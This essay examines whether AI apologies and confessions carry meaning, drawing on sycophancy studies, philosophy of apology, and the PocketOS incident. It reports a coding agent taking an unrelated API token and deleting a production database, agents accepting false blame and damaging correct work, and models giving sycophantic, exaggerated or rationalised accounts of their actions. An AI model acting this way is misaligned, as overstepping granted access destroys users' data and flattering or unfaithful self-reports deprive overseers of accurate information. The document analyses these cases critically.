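The absurd examples are weak evidence on their own, because a person might also play along with a story about a giraffe. A more ordinary complaint about planting radishes is harder to dismiss as a game. ChatGPT had never discussed radishes with the user, but it apologised for advising them to plant too late, said it had given timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised more careful advice in future.

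Copilot's reply to the false $130 loss, described earlier, is more ambiguous. "I'm really sorry to hear that" could express only sympathy. But Copilot also offered to provide the correct information "this time", which implies that the earlier information was wrong.

Controlled tests give a better idea than these anecdotes of how often models apologise without cause. In Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 14 models answered questions and then received scripted objections, whether or not their answers were right. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct. Of all 32,340 replies to objections, including those about explanations and advice, 33% contained an explicit apology.

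Models apologised more often when the user objected more strongly, even though the strong objections contained no more evidence than the mild ones. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections, such as "I don't think that's quite right", and in 42.4% of replies to strong ones, such as "That's completely false". In 59% of the apologies, the model kept its original claim, so a user who took "I apologise" to mean that the model had corrected itself would usually have been mistaken. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar problem when models correct a user's false statement, because they mix affirmation with disagreement in ways that obscure the correction.

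Other studies measure how often a model changes its answer. In an often-quoted result, Laban and colleagues (2023) found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) argues that such results depend heavily on how researchers word the test. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that wording also mattered in eleven newer commercial models. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user hesitantly disputed its answer. Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed in either case. A single rate of "giving in" is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular complaint.

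An agent that accepts false blame can do more damage than a chatbot, because it may try to fix something that wasn't broken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which some work was already correct. The agent then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. It couldn't access the facts needed to settle the matter, but files in its workspace supported the existing work, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The table gives results for four of the 14 models.

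| Model | Accepted false blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, the accusation concerned a website's security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed, yet it removed the certificate's settings and turned off the site's secure connection. The stronger models rarely accepted blame, but they still damaged some correct work, often after finding evidence that it was correct.

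Mao and colleagues designed these tasks to be hard to resolve, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often agents give false confessions in ordinary use. But the percentages differ greatly between models available in the same year.

### How much an apology tells the user

A user who complains and gets an apology may take it as confirmation that the model was wrong. The more often the model apologises when it was right, the weaker that evidence is.

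Suppose, using invented figures, that a model apologises in 95% of cases where it made an error and in 60% of cases where the user accused it wrongly. An apology then raises the odds that the model really made an error by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If 200 users complain and half of them are right, the model will apologise to 95 users who are right and 60 who are wrong. The chance that an apology follows a real error is therefore 95/155, or 61%, compared with 50% before the model replied.

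If only 20% of complaints are justified, the same apology raises the chance of a real error to just 28%. In both cases the apology is evidence of an error, but much weaker evidence than its confident wording suggests.

This model's refusals to apologise are more informative than its apologies. It refuses in 5% of cases where it was wrong and 40% of cases where it was right, so a refusal divides the odds of an error by eight. If half of complaints are justified, a refusal lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 11%.

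A similar calculation, using percentages from Alnasser and colleagues, tests whether an apology indicates that the model has changed its claim. The percentages imply that models apologised in about 39% of replies that changed the original claim and 30% of replies that kept it. Seeing an apology therefore multiplied the odds that the claim had changed by only about 1.3.

A model that rarely accepts false blame could give much more informative apologies. Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations, but suppose Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen-3.5-9B would each admit to 95% of their real errors. In tasks like these, an admission from Sonnet would multiply the odds that it had made a real error by about 27, and one from Qwen by about 1.4. The two admissions could have identical wording, so a user can't judge the value of an apology without knowing how the model responds to false accusations.

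### Excessive self-blame

Some models go beyond apologising and condemn themselves. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that Google was working to stop its Gemini model from writing comments such as "I am a failure". Other reports described Gemini deleting a whole project after similar comments.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured this behaviour in *Gemma Needs Help* by giving nine models various tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong. Another model then rated the distress expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. An ordinary apology for failing scored 1 or 2, and incoherent despair scored 9 or 10.

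In the longest test, with eight attempts at an impossible puzzle, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or above. The figure was below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini models also had raised scores. One reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash offered "deepest, most sincere apologies" for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve the puzzle, although there was no need to apologise for failing at an impossible task.

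Soligo and colleagues also looked for the stage of training where the difference arose. After pretraining alone, Gemma and the rival models Qwen and OLMo produced similar amounts of distressed text. Later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers then gave Gemma a little more preference training, using 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies. Its share of high-distress replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and it did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

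The cause of the behaviour is less certain. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Google's training, so they couldn't identify which part of it was responsible. They couldn't run the same comparison on Gemini because Google has not released its pretrained version. The results also don't settle whether the distressed text reflects some internal state, a role the model was playing, or patterns copied from frustrated people. The extra training reduced emotion-related signals inside Gemma as well as in its replies. That makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to hide them, but it doesn't show that Gemma ever felt anything.

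A few hundred examples nearly eliminated the self-blame, although the puzzles were still impossible. How harshly a model blames itself is therefore a poor guide to how serious its mistake was.

After deleting the company's database, the PocketOS agent confessed that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* doubts that a chatbot could apportion fault accurately, and says such a forceful confession would make the reporter worry that the mistake was really the user's. That worry may go too far, since the agent did delete the database, but the force of the confession is no evidence that the agent deserved all the blame.

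### Does it matter that the behaviour was learned?

The model learned to produce these apologies, but that doesn't necessarily rule them out as a form of accountability. AI Weirdness, however, calls them meaningless on the grounds that the model is just continuing an improvised scene. Magnus and colleagues similarly say that chatbots echo what humans say, but they also make arguments about agency that don't depend on where the words came from.

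Learning to apologise by imitation and reward does not by itself disqualify a machine's apologies, because children learn the same way and most human apologies would be disqualified too. Suppose Leo, aged four, knocks over his sister's tower of blocks. His father tells him to say sorry and praises him when he does. Leo may not understand the words, and his first apologies are probably close to rote. At twelve, he breaks her headphones, tells her before she finds out, and spends his pocket money on a new pair. Nobody would call this later apology empty just because he learned to say sorry through praise.

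Sensitivity to facts may be what changed between the two apologies. At twelve, Leo apologises for what he broke and objects when his sister blames him for something the cat did. Models vary in this respect. Huang and Zhang challenged models' answers to arithmetic problems, where they could check who was right. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and the pressure made it abandon wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without showing any new working, and abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

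Giving a model room to work also helps. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small open models that their answers didn't seem right. When Qwen3-4B had to reply briefly, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers. With room for a long reply, it corrected 43% of them and abandoned 14% of its right ones. Since 66% of its first answers were right, the corrections outweighed the losses:

(0.34 × 43.2) − (0.66 × 13.6) ≈ 5.7 percentage points.

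Another model in the study, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but abandoned only 20% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones. Its opening words therefore barely predicted whether it would change its answer. Qwen3-4B almost never opened with a concession, yet it was better at correcting itself.

Instructions can also reduce false confessions. When Mao and colleagues told two models to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the rate fell from 39% to 17%. So a model that learned to apologise from human text and rewards can still become more responsive to the facts.

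A second difference is that Leo gave up his pocket money and, by telling his sister first, risked her anger. A model gives up nothing when it writes an apology, so the reasoning about costly signals gives no reason to think the apology is sincere. Developers could penalise unwarranted apologies during training, much as Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement. This could make apologies more informative, because the model would produce fewer of them when it had done nothing wrong, though it would still give up nothing by apologising.

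The remaining difference is how the apology affects later conduct. If Leo's apology is worth much, he will be more careful with his sister's things next week. ChatGPT's promise to give better advice about radishes had no effect on its answers to other users. Retraining or a saved note could improve a model's later behaviour, but either would work just as well if the model had never apologised.

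## Whether an AI agent's words can count as an apology

Suppose the photography studio's agent deletes a couple's wedding pictures and writes to them, "I'm sorry. I deleted your photographs, and I should have checked for another copy." From a human assistant, those words would be an apology. Magnus and colleagues argue that from a chatbot they are at most a rote apology, like the bank's recording, for two reasons:

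- Apologising is something a speaker does, and doing it requires beliefs and intentions, including beliefs about oneself. Chatbots have none.
- An apology repairs a relationship between moral agents, who can answer for what they did and resolve to change. Chatbots are not moral agents.

Either reason, if correct, is enough to show that the agent did not apologise, so anyone who thinks it did has to answer both. The argument is about chatbots, but agents run on the same kind of language model, so the argument also applies to them unless their logs, tools and saved notes make a difference. Magnus and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no scholar who had defended the opposite view. The best objections therefore come from philosophers working on related subjects, such as assertion and blame.

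### Doing something by saying it

The British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people can perform some acts by saying that they are performing them. For example, someone who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" has made a promise. Austin called sentences used this way performatives, and "I apologise" is one of his standard examples.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes two ways a performative can fail. In a misfire, the act doesn't happen. A passer-by who announces a new name for an ocean liner hasn't named it, because they lack the authority. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of a standard. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of going has still made a promise, though an insincere one. The philosopher John Searle made sincerity a general condition of speech acts. Each kind expresses a state of mind, such as intention for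 a promise or regret for an apology, and the speaker is sincere only if they are in that state.

So if the studio's agent regrets nothing, that alone shows only that its apology is insincere. A teenager who mutters "sorry" without meaning it has still apologised, though badly. Magnus and colleagues need something closer to a misfire, where the words fail to perform the act at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person talking in their sleep who says, "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower." The sleeper has made no promise, because they didn't mean anything by the words. Is the agent like the teenager, who could have meant the apology, or like the sleeper, who couldn't have meant the promise?

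### Beliefs about the world and about oneself

On a common view, a person who sincerely asserts something believes it and intends to communicate it. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, they can't assert anything, and Magnus and colleagues infer that chatbots can't apologise either.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think chatbots may have something like beliefs. They cite an experiment on two LLaMA models in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Another team found internal states that represented a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering those states. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may serve some of the functions of intentions.

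They conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which have only some of the features of assertion, or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The toddler half understands the words and has a rough grasp of the rules for using them. Two other philosophers, Green and Michel, object that asserting and promising don't come in degrees. But children seem to acquire the ability gradually, and it would be odd if a child went from making noises to making assertions in a single moment.

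Magnus and colleagues doubt the evidence that chatbots have belief-like states, but they also argue that even if chatbots could assert things, an apology requires a belief about oneself. When Maya hears a friend say "I am angry", she concludes that the friend is angry, not that she herself is. A system trained on other people's sentences can learn to write "I" without acquiring any beliefs about itself. To apologise for the photographs, the agent would have to represent that it deleted them, not merely that somebody did.

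Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) report a relevant experiment, run for a different purpose, in *From Apology to Action*. They paired copies of the same model in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10. Each player is therefore better off defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

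The researchers told each copy how the last round had gone and asked whether it wanted to apologise. They then showed each copy the other's answer and asked for its next move. A player has the clearest reason to apologise if it alone defected, and little reason if it alone cooperated. These two cases are the same round seen from opposite sides, so a model can respond appropriately only if it keeps track of which player it is.

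The first column of figures below shows how much more often each model apologised after its own defection than after its partner's, when it could also see one earlier round. The second shows how often it cooperated after apologising for its own defection, with and without that earlier round visible.

| Model | Extra apologies after its own defection | Cooperated after apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 points | 99% |
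| GPT-5.5 | +95 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 points | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 points | 48% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 almost always apologised for their own defections and rarely for their partner's. Mistral did not distinguish between the two. Without the earlier round, it apologised every time its partner had exploited it.

At least some models, then, reliably connect the "you" in a prompt with the "I" in an apology. Magnus and colleagues grant that chatbots can sometimes handle pronouns correctly, but deny that this amounts to the self-awareness that first-person beliefs require. They may be right, but if so, the lack of self-awareness makes no visible difference in this task, and their argument depends on a view of self-awareness that such experiments can't confirm or refute.

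### Remorse as a feeling or as a role

Bovens holds that a genuine apology has an emotional component as well as a recognition of the wrong. If that emotion must be felt remorse, an agent's apology is probably insincere, since there is little evidence that language models feel anything.

In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich (2015) argues that people don't need to feel remorse at the moment they apologise. He imagines waiting outside an office to apologise to someone he has wronged. When the person comes out, Helmreich is fully convinced that he did wrong and owes an apology, but he notices no pang of regret. He says it would be absurd to go home and wait for the feeling, because apologies should be prompt.

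A functionalist would go further and say that a machine could have remorse without feeling anything, so its apology could satisfy Searle's condition. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Remorse would then be whatever state arises when someone recognises that they did wrong and leads them to admit it, put it right and avoid doing it again.

If remorse is a role, an agent's conduct is evidence of it. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude cooperated in 73% of cases after apologising for its own defection, compared with 41% when it hadn't apologised. Gemini and GPT-5.5 cooperated even more reliably, but they always apologised after defecting, so there were no cases without an apology to compare.

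Mistral sometimes cooperated less after apologising, so whatever produces its apologies doesn't affect its behaviour the way remorse does. After both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% of the time if it hadn't. The models also chose a reason for apologising from a list. When only Mistral had defected and it chose "repair trust", both players defected in the next round in about half of the games.

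The other three models' behaviour is consistent with a functional kind of remorse but doesn't establish it. The prompt for the next move repeated the apologies, so a model may have cooperated only because cooperation naturally followed from a friendly exchange. Nobody was hurt, and the game ended after one more move. A state that played the full role of remorse would also have to affect conduct in other settings, including ones that involved no apology. Ufeoshi and colleagues make no claim about sincerity.

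Even a full and honest set of admissions may not be an apology. In another of Helmreich's examples, Jack has revealed Jill's secret and she confronts him. In answer to her questions, he admits that he told, that it was wrong and that he regrets it, and says that he obviously won't do it again. Jack has admitted everything Jill could want, but he hasn't apologised, partly because he has only answered her questions. Similarly, the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken only when someone asked. By Helmreich's standard, that confession would not count as an apology even if a person had written it.

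### Answering to the victim

The argument from moral agency starts from the claim, made by Magnus and colleagues, that someone who accepts an apology treats the offender as accountable and as able to make a credible commitment to behave better. Both parties have to recognise each other as moral agents. A dog can't apologise to its owner, though the owner may meaningfully apologise to the dog for neglecting it.

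Magnus and colleagues give several reasons for putting chatbots on the same side of this line as the dog. Chatbots can't make plans or cultivate long relationships, and many forget a conversation once the user closes it. They also tend to apologise without cause. A person who did that might be showing deference, but nobody would give their apologies much weight.

The point about memory is weaker now. The paper's examples date from November 2023 to November 2024, and most involve chatbots that started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. An agent with saved notes and a task list can carry a plan from one session to the next. Even having no future sessions wouldn't by itself rule out an apology. Helmreich points out that a dying person can sincerely apologise to a friend, although they have no future in which to behave better.

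Magnus and colleagues reply that better performance after an apology doesn't show a change of heart. Suppose the studio's agent apologises and saves itself a note to compare files by content before deleting any. If it reads the note next week and checks, something it did when it apologised has changed its conduct, much as a person's resolution would. But the note doesn't make the agent answerable to the couple. They can't demand that it keep its word, and someone at the studio could delete the note without asking them.

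Accountability is the harder problem for a machine. *What Goes On When We Apologize?* argues that an apology makes the apologiser personally accountable to the victim for honouring the obligation in future. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, think even stating a fact requires something similar, because a speaker must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. Williams and Bayne take this to mean that listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker.

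Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since users can learn how reliable a chatbot is and developers use people's ratings to train it. The obstacle is the last condition, that the speaker can be sanctioned. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. Complaints change how it works, but nobody can sanction it because it has nothing to lose.

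Williams and Bayne answer that toddlers lose little when people stop believing them, and that toddlers and chatbots have much else that the thermometer lacks, such as the ability to defend or explain a statement. That is a good reason not to require full accountability before counting something as an assertion. It is a weaker defence of AI apologies, because an assertion can be useful to a listener whoever made it, whereas an apology is supposed to put the speaker under an obligation to the victim.

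Helmreich compares that obligation to a debt. Albie takes Annie's book without asking, and she buys another copy because she thinks she has lost hers. If he only pays her for the new copy, he treats her as someone whose things he may take as long as he pays. If he also apologises, he acknowledges that the money is less than he owes and asks her to accept it anyway. An agent can write the same words, but it is hard to see how it could owe the couple anything, or what they could release it from.

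The agent's words might still make some moral difference. Helmreich thinks conduct can be insulting whatever the person has in mind. Someone who turns away from a speaker, even if only distracted, treats the speaker's words as unimportant. If that applies to machines, an agent that deleted the wedding photographs and went straight on to the next folder would be treating the loss as acceptable, and saying sorry would avoid the insult. But Helmreich also says a real apology takes a stance, which means acting for the right reason. In this case, the reason is that the couple should never have been wronged. An agent could therefore avoid the insult without apologising in his sense.

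Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025) holds that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Löhr thinks we must therefore either accept that chatbots don't really speak, and that people are mistaken about what they produce, or broaden the notion of responsibility.

### Pretending that a chatbot apologises

Whether an AI agent's apology is real may not matter if treating it as real is useful. Mallory (2023) defends this approach for assertions, arguing that users can pretend a chatbot is telling them something and still learn about the world, much as they learn from a measuring instrument.

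Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but say it doesn't work for apologies. They compare two kinds of make-believe. A child on a sofa pretends to drive a fire engine. The child is interested in the imaginary fire engine, and a bathtub would do as well as the sofa. An adult who tells a friend to "find Orion's belt and look up" also uses a fiction, since there is no hunter in the sky, but uses it to direct the friend's eyes to real stars.

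Pretending that a chatbot asserts something is like using Orion. If its output reads "the museum closes at five", the user can treat this as testimony and arrive on time. Pretending that it apologises is more like playing on the sofa. The user can imagine that the chatbot has regrets and good intentions, but learns nothing about the museum. Magnus and colleagues also imagine a video-game character who apologises for forgetting the player's real birthday. Treating that as a real apology seems to have no use outside the game.

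Williams and Bayne reject the make-believe account even for assertions, because it implies that a chatbot is no more a speaker than a calculator is, only a more convincing prop. If they are right, people who talk to chatbots aren't just pretending, and a chatbot's apology might count as a partial apology rather than a fictional one.

Magnus and colleagues concede that users could learn something about the world from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Pretending that the apologies were sincere would then be useful, just as it is useful to pretend that the stars of Orion form a hunter.

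Some newer models come close to half of this. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rarely accepted blame in the tests with false accusations. There is less evidence that apologies track the gravity of the harm. Gemma produced its most despairing messages about unsolvable puzzles. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated, but only in the version where cooperating cost each of them 5 points instead of 2. Those apologies depended on how bad the outcome was, although neither player had done anything wrong.

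An apology that perfectly tracked fault and seriousness would be valuable, but only for the information it gave. The couple would learn just as much from the message "Serious error, caused by this agent". The concession is therefore a reason to want well-calibrated apologies from machines, but not to think that the machines are apologising.

### Blaming a machine

Apologies usually respond to blame, or try to forestall it. If it makes sense to blame an AI system, perhaps it makes sense for the system to apologise.

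In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems even if they can't deserve it. They consider six things that blame does between people and ask which of these it could still do to a machine. The last column adds a question relevant to apologies.

| What blame does | Could it do this with an AI system? | Does the system have to respond? |
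|---|---|---|
| Gives the guilty what they deserve | Probably not, since blame doesn't seem to harm it | It has to suffer |
| Changes the target's behaviour | Yes, if the system can learn from blame | Yes |
| Starts a conversation about the wrong | Not yet with the system, but people can discuss it among themselves | Only if it is part of the conversation |
| Protests at the victim's treatment | Yes | No |
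| Shows what the blamer stands for | Yes | No |
| Adjusts a relationship | Yes | No, but it must be able to meet or breach a standard |

One of their examples is a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn the car stand up for themselves and show others that they care about safety, whether or not the car can register the complaint. People condemn long-dead slaveholders for similar reasons.

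Much of the case for blaming machines therefore doesn't support apologies from them. People have good reasons to blame the dead, for example, even though the dead can't apologise. Altehenger and Menges also doubt that current systems can take part in a moral conversation, because the systems can't explain how they reached their decisions and it is unclear whether they can ask for or receive forgiveness.

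Blame that adjusts a relationship is more promising. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which a butler draws up the staff plan. An employer who found the butler careless might give the task to someone else. If an AI system took over the plan and neglected it, its users would have the same reason to stop relying on it.

The studio could respond to its agent in this way, and the agent's message could help. "I was supposed to check for copies, and I didn't" identifies a standard and who breached it, which the studio can use to decide what the agent should have access to in future. The message would be a thin sort of apology. If it is true, it admits a failure to someone entitled to expect better, but it involves no remorse and no debt. A system can be a suitable target for this kind of blame without being capable of a fuller apology.

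### Four hard cases

When Leo, aged four, knocks over his sister's tower and says sorry because his father tells him to, he hardly has the beliefs, intentions and accountability that a full apology requires. His father could be seen as the one apologising, although it was Leo who knocked over the tower. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar view of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour, on which she speaks only as his proxy and he is responsible for what she says.

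It is more natural to call Leo's words a partial apology, by analogy with the toddler's partial assertion. Altehenger and Menges suggest that blaming children may be acceptable for its good effects, even when they don't fully deserve it, and the same could be true of teaching them to apologise. A standard that excludes every AI apology for lacking full moral agency would exclude Leo's too. But someone could accept Leo's partial apology without accepting the agent's, because his sister's anger can hurt him and he has a relationship with her that he can damage or repair.

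Another example is Nora, who can't form new memories and keeps a diary. She reads that yesterday she left a friend waiting outside a hospital, and she phones to apologise. Most people would accept this as an apology, although she doesn't remember doing it. The diary gives her good reason to believe she did it, and she is sorry now.

An agent that reads its log before apologising has evidence similar to Nora's diary. Copilot, which apologised for a $130 loss it had no record of, was more like Nora apologising without opening the diary. Her case shows that an apology doesn't require remembering the wrong. But Nora is still the person who left her friend waiting, and the friend can hold her to account tomorrow, even if someone has to show her the diary again.

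The studio might replace the agent's model after the deletion but keep the agent's name, notes and permissions. The new model might then read the log and write, "I'm sorry I deleted your photographs." If "I" refers to the model, the sentence is false, like a new employee's claim to have made a predecessor's mistake. The new model had no control over the deletion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can apologise only for what was in some sense under their control.

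"I" might instead refer to the agent as a system that continues through a change of model, as a government continues through an election. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that a present government can take responsibility for wrongs it didn't commit because the institution continues. Its representative doesn't need to feel remorse, so a machine's lack of feeling would matter less. But the representative needs authority to speak for the institution, and the test of sincerity is what follows, such as compensation or changed practices. *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Bennett, 2026) describes critics who complain that European governments have offered only "statements of regret" without acknowledging responsibility.

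The comparison fits the studio better than the agent. The studio still exists, can pay the couple, and can decide what its software may delete. A newly installed model can truthfully report what its predecessor did, but it would need the studio's authority to offer more than regret.

Finally, suppose the studio runs two copies of one model, and only copy A deletes the photographs, but copy B apologises to the couple. The copies had the same training, and B might well have done the same with the same instructions, but people don't apologise for what they would have done. If one of two very similar twins crashes a car, the other can be sorry about it but can't accept the blame.

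Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how models behave in such cases, because both players in each game were copies of one model. When only one copy had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually apologised as the defector and not as the victim. In all 30 such games without history, both Mistral copies apologised and then defected. The prompt called the other player "your opponent", so the results show how well the models kept track of their roles, but not whether they had any notion of being copies.

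Instead of saying sorry, Copy B could more usefully tell the couple that another copy deleted the photographs and that Copy B, which runs on the same model, might make the same mistake. It would not be taking blame for something it didn't do, and the studio would have a reason to check what every other copy can delete.

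## Whether the agent's confession is a true account of what happened

An admission can be useful even if nobody is sorry, but only if it is true. After an incident, an agent often writes a confession, a message about what it did and which rules it broke. Suppose the studio's agent tells the couple, "I deleted the folder June-wedding at 2.14 pm. My instructions were to look for another copy first. I skipped that step because I assumed the folder was a duplicate."

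The studio can check the deletion against the agent's command log, and the claim about instructions against the text it gave the agent. The assumption about duplicates is much harder to check, because an agent may record no reason when it acts. If it gives a reason only later, when somebody asks, that reason may be a guess that fits the facts.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The main source for what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a statement by the company's founder, Crane. Railway, which hosted the database, has confirmed the central facts.

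On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use. The agent was Cursor's coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers.

A program needs an API token, a string of characters that lets it give commands to another company's service, to delete a volume. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, according to Crane, did not know that it could also delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold both the production database, which contained the live data customers relied on, and its backups.

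On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

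The deleted data could be recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), a report for ABC News, quotes Crane as announcing on Sunday that Cooper had stepped in and got the data restored within 30 minutes. Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* dates the announcement to Monday. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that Railway kept two sets of backups: the customer's own, which looked unavailable after the deletion, and separate "disaster backups" at another site. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specified which set supplied the recovered data.

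News reports sometimes confused the companies involved. Leib, for example, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, although PocketOS got its coding tool and its hosting from different vendors. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* mentions a request to Anthropic, but neither report includes a reply.

### Checking the confession

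Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and published its answer. The table compares the main claims with the other evidence.

| The agent's claim | What could confirm it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation | Crane agrees |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | The log of its commands | Crane published no log |
| It broke a rule against destructive git commands | The text of the rule | The deletion wasn't a git command |
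| It violated every principle it was given | The full set of instructions | Crane didn't publish the full set |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning written before the deletion | Crane quoted none |
| The deletion was irreversible | An attempt at recovery | Railway recovered the data |

The rule that the agent quoted begins, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that stores the history of a project's files, and the agent's request to Railway didn't involve it. The agent argued that deleting a volume was "far worse than a force push", a git command that can overwrite a project's shared history. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it is an interpretation, and Crane presented it as an admission that the agent had broken a specific safety rule.

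The claim to have violated "every principle" is also doubtful. The agent listed four failings to support it: guessing, acting without being asked, not understanding the action and not reading the documentation. Crane says the rules it mentioned are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, but four failings don't establish that it broke every rule in both. A sycophantic model might well confess to more than it did when its user is angry.

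The agent had better grounds for calling the deletion irreversible. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The agent's description matched what Railway told its customers but was wrong about PocketOS's data.

### What the confession left out

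In the confession Crane published, the agent blames itself in sweeping terms but leaves out how it got the token. Crane says it went looking for one and took it from an unrelated file. This is the most surprising omission, because using a token intended for another purpose is arguably worse than not reading the documentation.

It also left out several weaknesses in the systems around it:

- The token gave access to everything in the account, although PocketOS needed it only for domains.
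- Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
- Railway's website delayed the same kind of deletion by 48 hours, but the API didn't.
- The ordinary backups disappeared along with the data, and the most recent other backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to staging should have protected the production database, but none of the limits Abdelwahab lists would let a customer create a token that could only manage domains.

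These omissions matter because people may use a confession to decide what to fix. Someone who read only the agent's message would conclude that it should guess less and ask more, but PocketOS had already given it similar rules. A narrower token or a delayed deletion would have protected the data whatever the agent was thinking. Railway later added the delay, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that API deletions previously had "no recovery path".

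The agent may not have known about some of these weaknesses, so leaving them out wasn't necessarily dishonest. It was answering the question of why it had made the deletion, which tends to prompt an account of the agent's own failings. Crane could have asked instead what had made the deletion possible. Who is responsible for the access the agent had is a separate question.

### Why a model may not know its own reasons

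When Crane asked for an explanation, the model could use the conversation and the record of its commands. After a disaster, a likely reply to "why did you do it?" is a reason that fits those facts, and the model can produce one whether or not that reason played any part in the deletion.

Suppose the studio's agent deleted the wedding folder because its name resembled one in an example the agent had read earlier. If the studio asked why, the agent might still say it had assumed the folder was a duplicate. That sounds like an ordinary careless mistake, so the studio would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The studio might then add a better check for duplicates and leave the misleading example in place.

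People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own actions. In a 1977 review of experiments, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality. They couldn't directly observe what had influenced them, so they gave a reason that sounded right.

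Researchers can test models in a similar way by planting a hint in a question. If a model's answer changes when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents, models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. When other researchers asked models to explain biased answers, the models generally gave rationalisations that left out the bias.

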